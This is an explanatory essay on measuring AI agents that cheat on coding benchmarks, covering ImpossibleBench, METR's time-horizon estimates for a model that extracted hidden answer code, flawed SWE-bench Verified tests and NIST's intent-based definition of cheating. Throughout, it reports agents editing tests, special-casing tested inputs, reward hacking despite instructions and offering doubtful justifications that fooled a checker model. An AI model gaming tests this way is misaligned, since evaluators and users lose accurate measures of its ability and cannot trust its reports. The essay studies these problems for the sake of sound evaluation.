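If a test contradicts the description of a task, an agent that follows the description should fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this fact to measure cheating without judging each run separately. Its tasks come from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to large, real programs).

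A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces a correct expected result with a wrong one, for example by requiring an answer of 3 where the description implies 2. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different result for the same input. The researchers discarded altered SWE-bench tasks whose tests passed with the original human repair or with no repair at all, which left 349 tasks. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, but it had no standard solutions, so the researchers couldn't check them in this way.

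The agents could read and edit the tests, and could try again after failing. They were instructed to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify the tests. On SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes, GPT-5 still passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. With conflicting changes, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Rates were lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one-off changes.

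These rates depended heavily on what the agents were allowed to do. When the agents couldn't see the tests, they almost never passed the altered tasks, but they also did worse on the unaltered ones. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the unaltered tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, which was the Claude models' main method, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that treats the tested cases specially. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Opus 4.1.

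The wording of the instructions mattered too. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting changes, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% under the two loosest sets of instructions. The strictest set cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The loosest set told the agents to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so whether passing counts as cheating under that set is debatable. But both models also passed more than 85% without the demand to pass all the tests.

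A pass shows that the code does something the description doesn't call for, but not why. Zhong and colleagues found that passes were rare when the tests were hidden, and that most came from code written to handle a wide range of unexpected tests. In another case, Opus 4.1 justified matching a wrong test by saying that the code preserved compatibility with older versions. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and a second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Such checkers caught 86% to 89% of the passes on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

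The benchmark also can't show how often an agent would cheat when an honest solution exists, but newer measurements do. According to Rogero, the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set. The software company Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution instead of working one out.

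These rates are hard to compare because the agents had different tasks and different access, and the evaluators counted different things. This may be partly why the evidence on how capability relates to cheating is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models cheated less.

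### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The measure was the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself may finish much sooner.

To get this figure, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then gives the model six runs at each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

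$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the predicted chance of success is one half.

METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, the model Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. It treated the suspect runs in three ways.

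| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If $\beta$ were 1 (an invented value), horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would mean success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on 16-hour tasks. When the success rate on long tasks is already high, a modest change in it can move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

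Each treatment also measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often Sol produced an honest solution. This may understate its ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success estimates how often Sol could get a passing result by any means, which is a poor guide to its performance on work where no such shortcut exists. Discarding the runs would be fair if Sol had cheated on tasks at random, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

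If METR identified every case correctly, the first and last treatments give a lower and an upper bound on what Sol could have done honestly. In METR's usual process, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then check them and decide whether to change the score. An earlier comparison suggests that such methods miss some cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports five cases of cheating by one model that were found by a check for unusually high scores or a review by a language model. Both methods found two of the cases, the review alone found another two, and the check alone found one.

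METR instead judged Sol's abilities from benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A test can also fail an agent that has done what the task asks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each built from a real repair to a public program. In the standard version, the model gets a description of the fault but not the tests, and its repair must pass every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each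 problem.

In the audit, 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests, for example, ran only if the repair contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. One problem's tests, for example, covered all three faults fixed by the original repair, but its description included only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

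The audit covered problems that were already troublesome, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve any of these without inside knowledge, the best honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%. (OpenAI calls the flawed problems extremely difficult or impossible, so the true ceiling may be a little higher.)

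Success on such problems can be a warning sign, as on ImpossibleBench. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the program had introduced it. OpenAI then tested three models from different companies and found that each could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. These models had not broken any rules, but their scores partly measured what was in their training data.

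A test with an unstated requirement also makes it harder to distinguish cheating from competence. Suppose an agent writes a correct repair, then looks at the hidden tests and renames a function to match them. It has broken the rules, but its passing score is accurate because the repair is correct, whereas an honest agent with the same repair would have failed. The skilled applicant who exaggerated her hours was in the same position.

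OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that benchmark too.

### Rules that nobody stated

For the purpose of measurement, NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, because the result may then not carry over to other settings. The solution doesn't have to break a stated rule, since rules can forbid only what someone thought to write down. The definition also applies whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome. Exploiting loopholes also makes comparisons unfair, since it puts models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage.

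By this standard, an agent can game a test even if nobody told it the test's limits. This fits the definition of gaming, which depends only on the score and the target, not on what the agent knew or intended. The pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals was never told to ignore them, but its score was still misleading.

The evaluator's intent matters because the same action can be good work in one setting and cheating in another. NIST mentions that agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about later versions of a program in its version history. An engineer who found a finished fix there would usually be right to use it, since her employer wants a working program. But if an agent uses that fix during a test, the evaluator learns very little about whether it could have worked out the fix itself.

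But relying on intent is a problem if evaluators can decide after a run what they had meant to forbid. They can then dismiss any surprising success as cheating, just as the hiring company could dismiss every successful trick as outside its claim. Some surprising solutions are better than the one the evaluator had in mind. Publishing the result under each treatment, as METR did for Sol, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the evaluators' verdicts.

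Judging the agent is different from judging the measurement. An agent that breaks a clear rule gives much more evidence about how it treats instructions than one that uses a loophole nobody mentioned. But stating a rule doesn't always prevent cheating. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per version, so the differences may be due to chance.

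The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench worked far better for GPT-5, perhaps because they described the situation and specified what to do in it. The models and tasks also differed, though, so the wording may not be the reason. When evaluators foresee a shortcut, they can also remove it from the environment. If they delete a program's later history before the test, no agent can copy the repair from it, and nobody has to decide whether the agent should have known not to.
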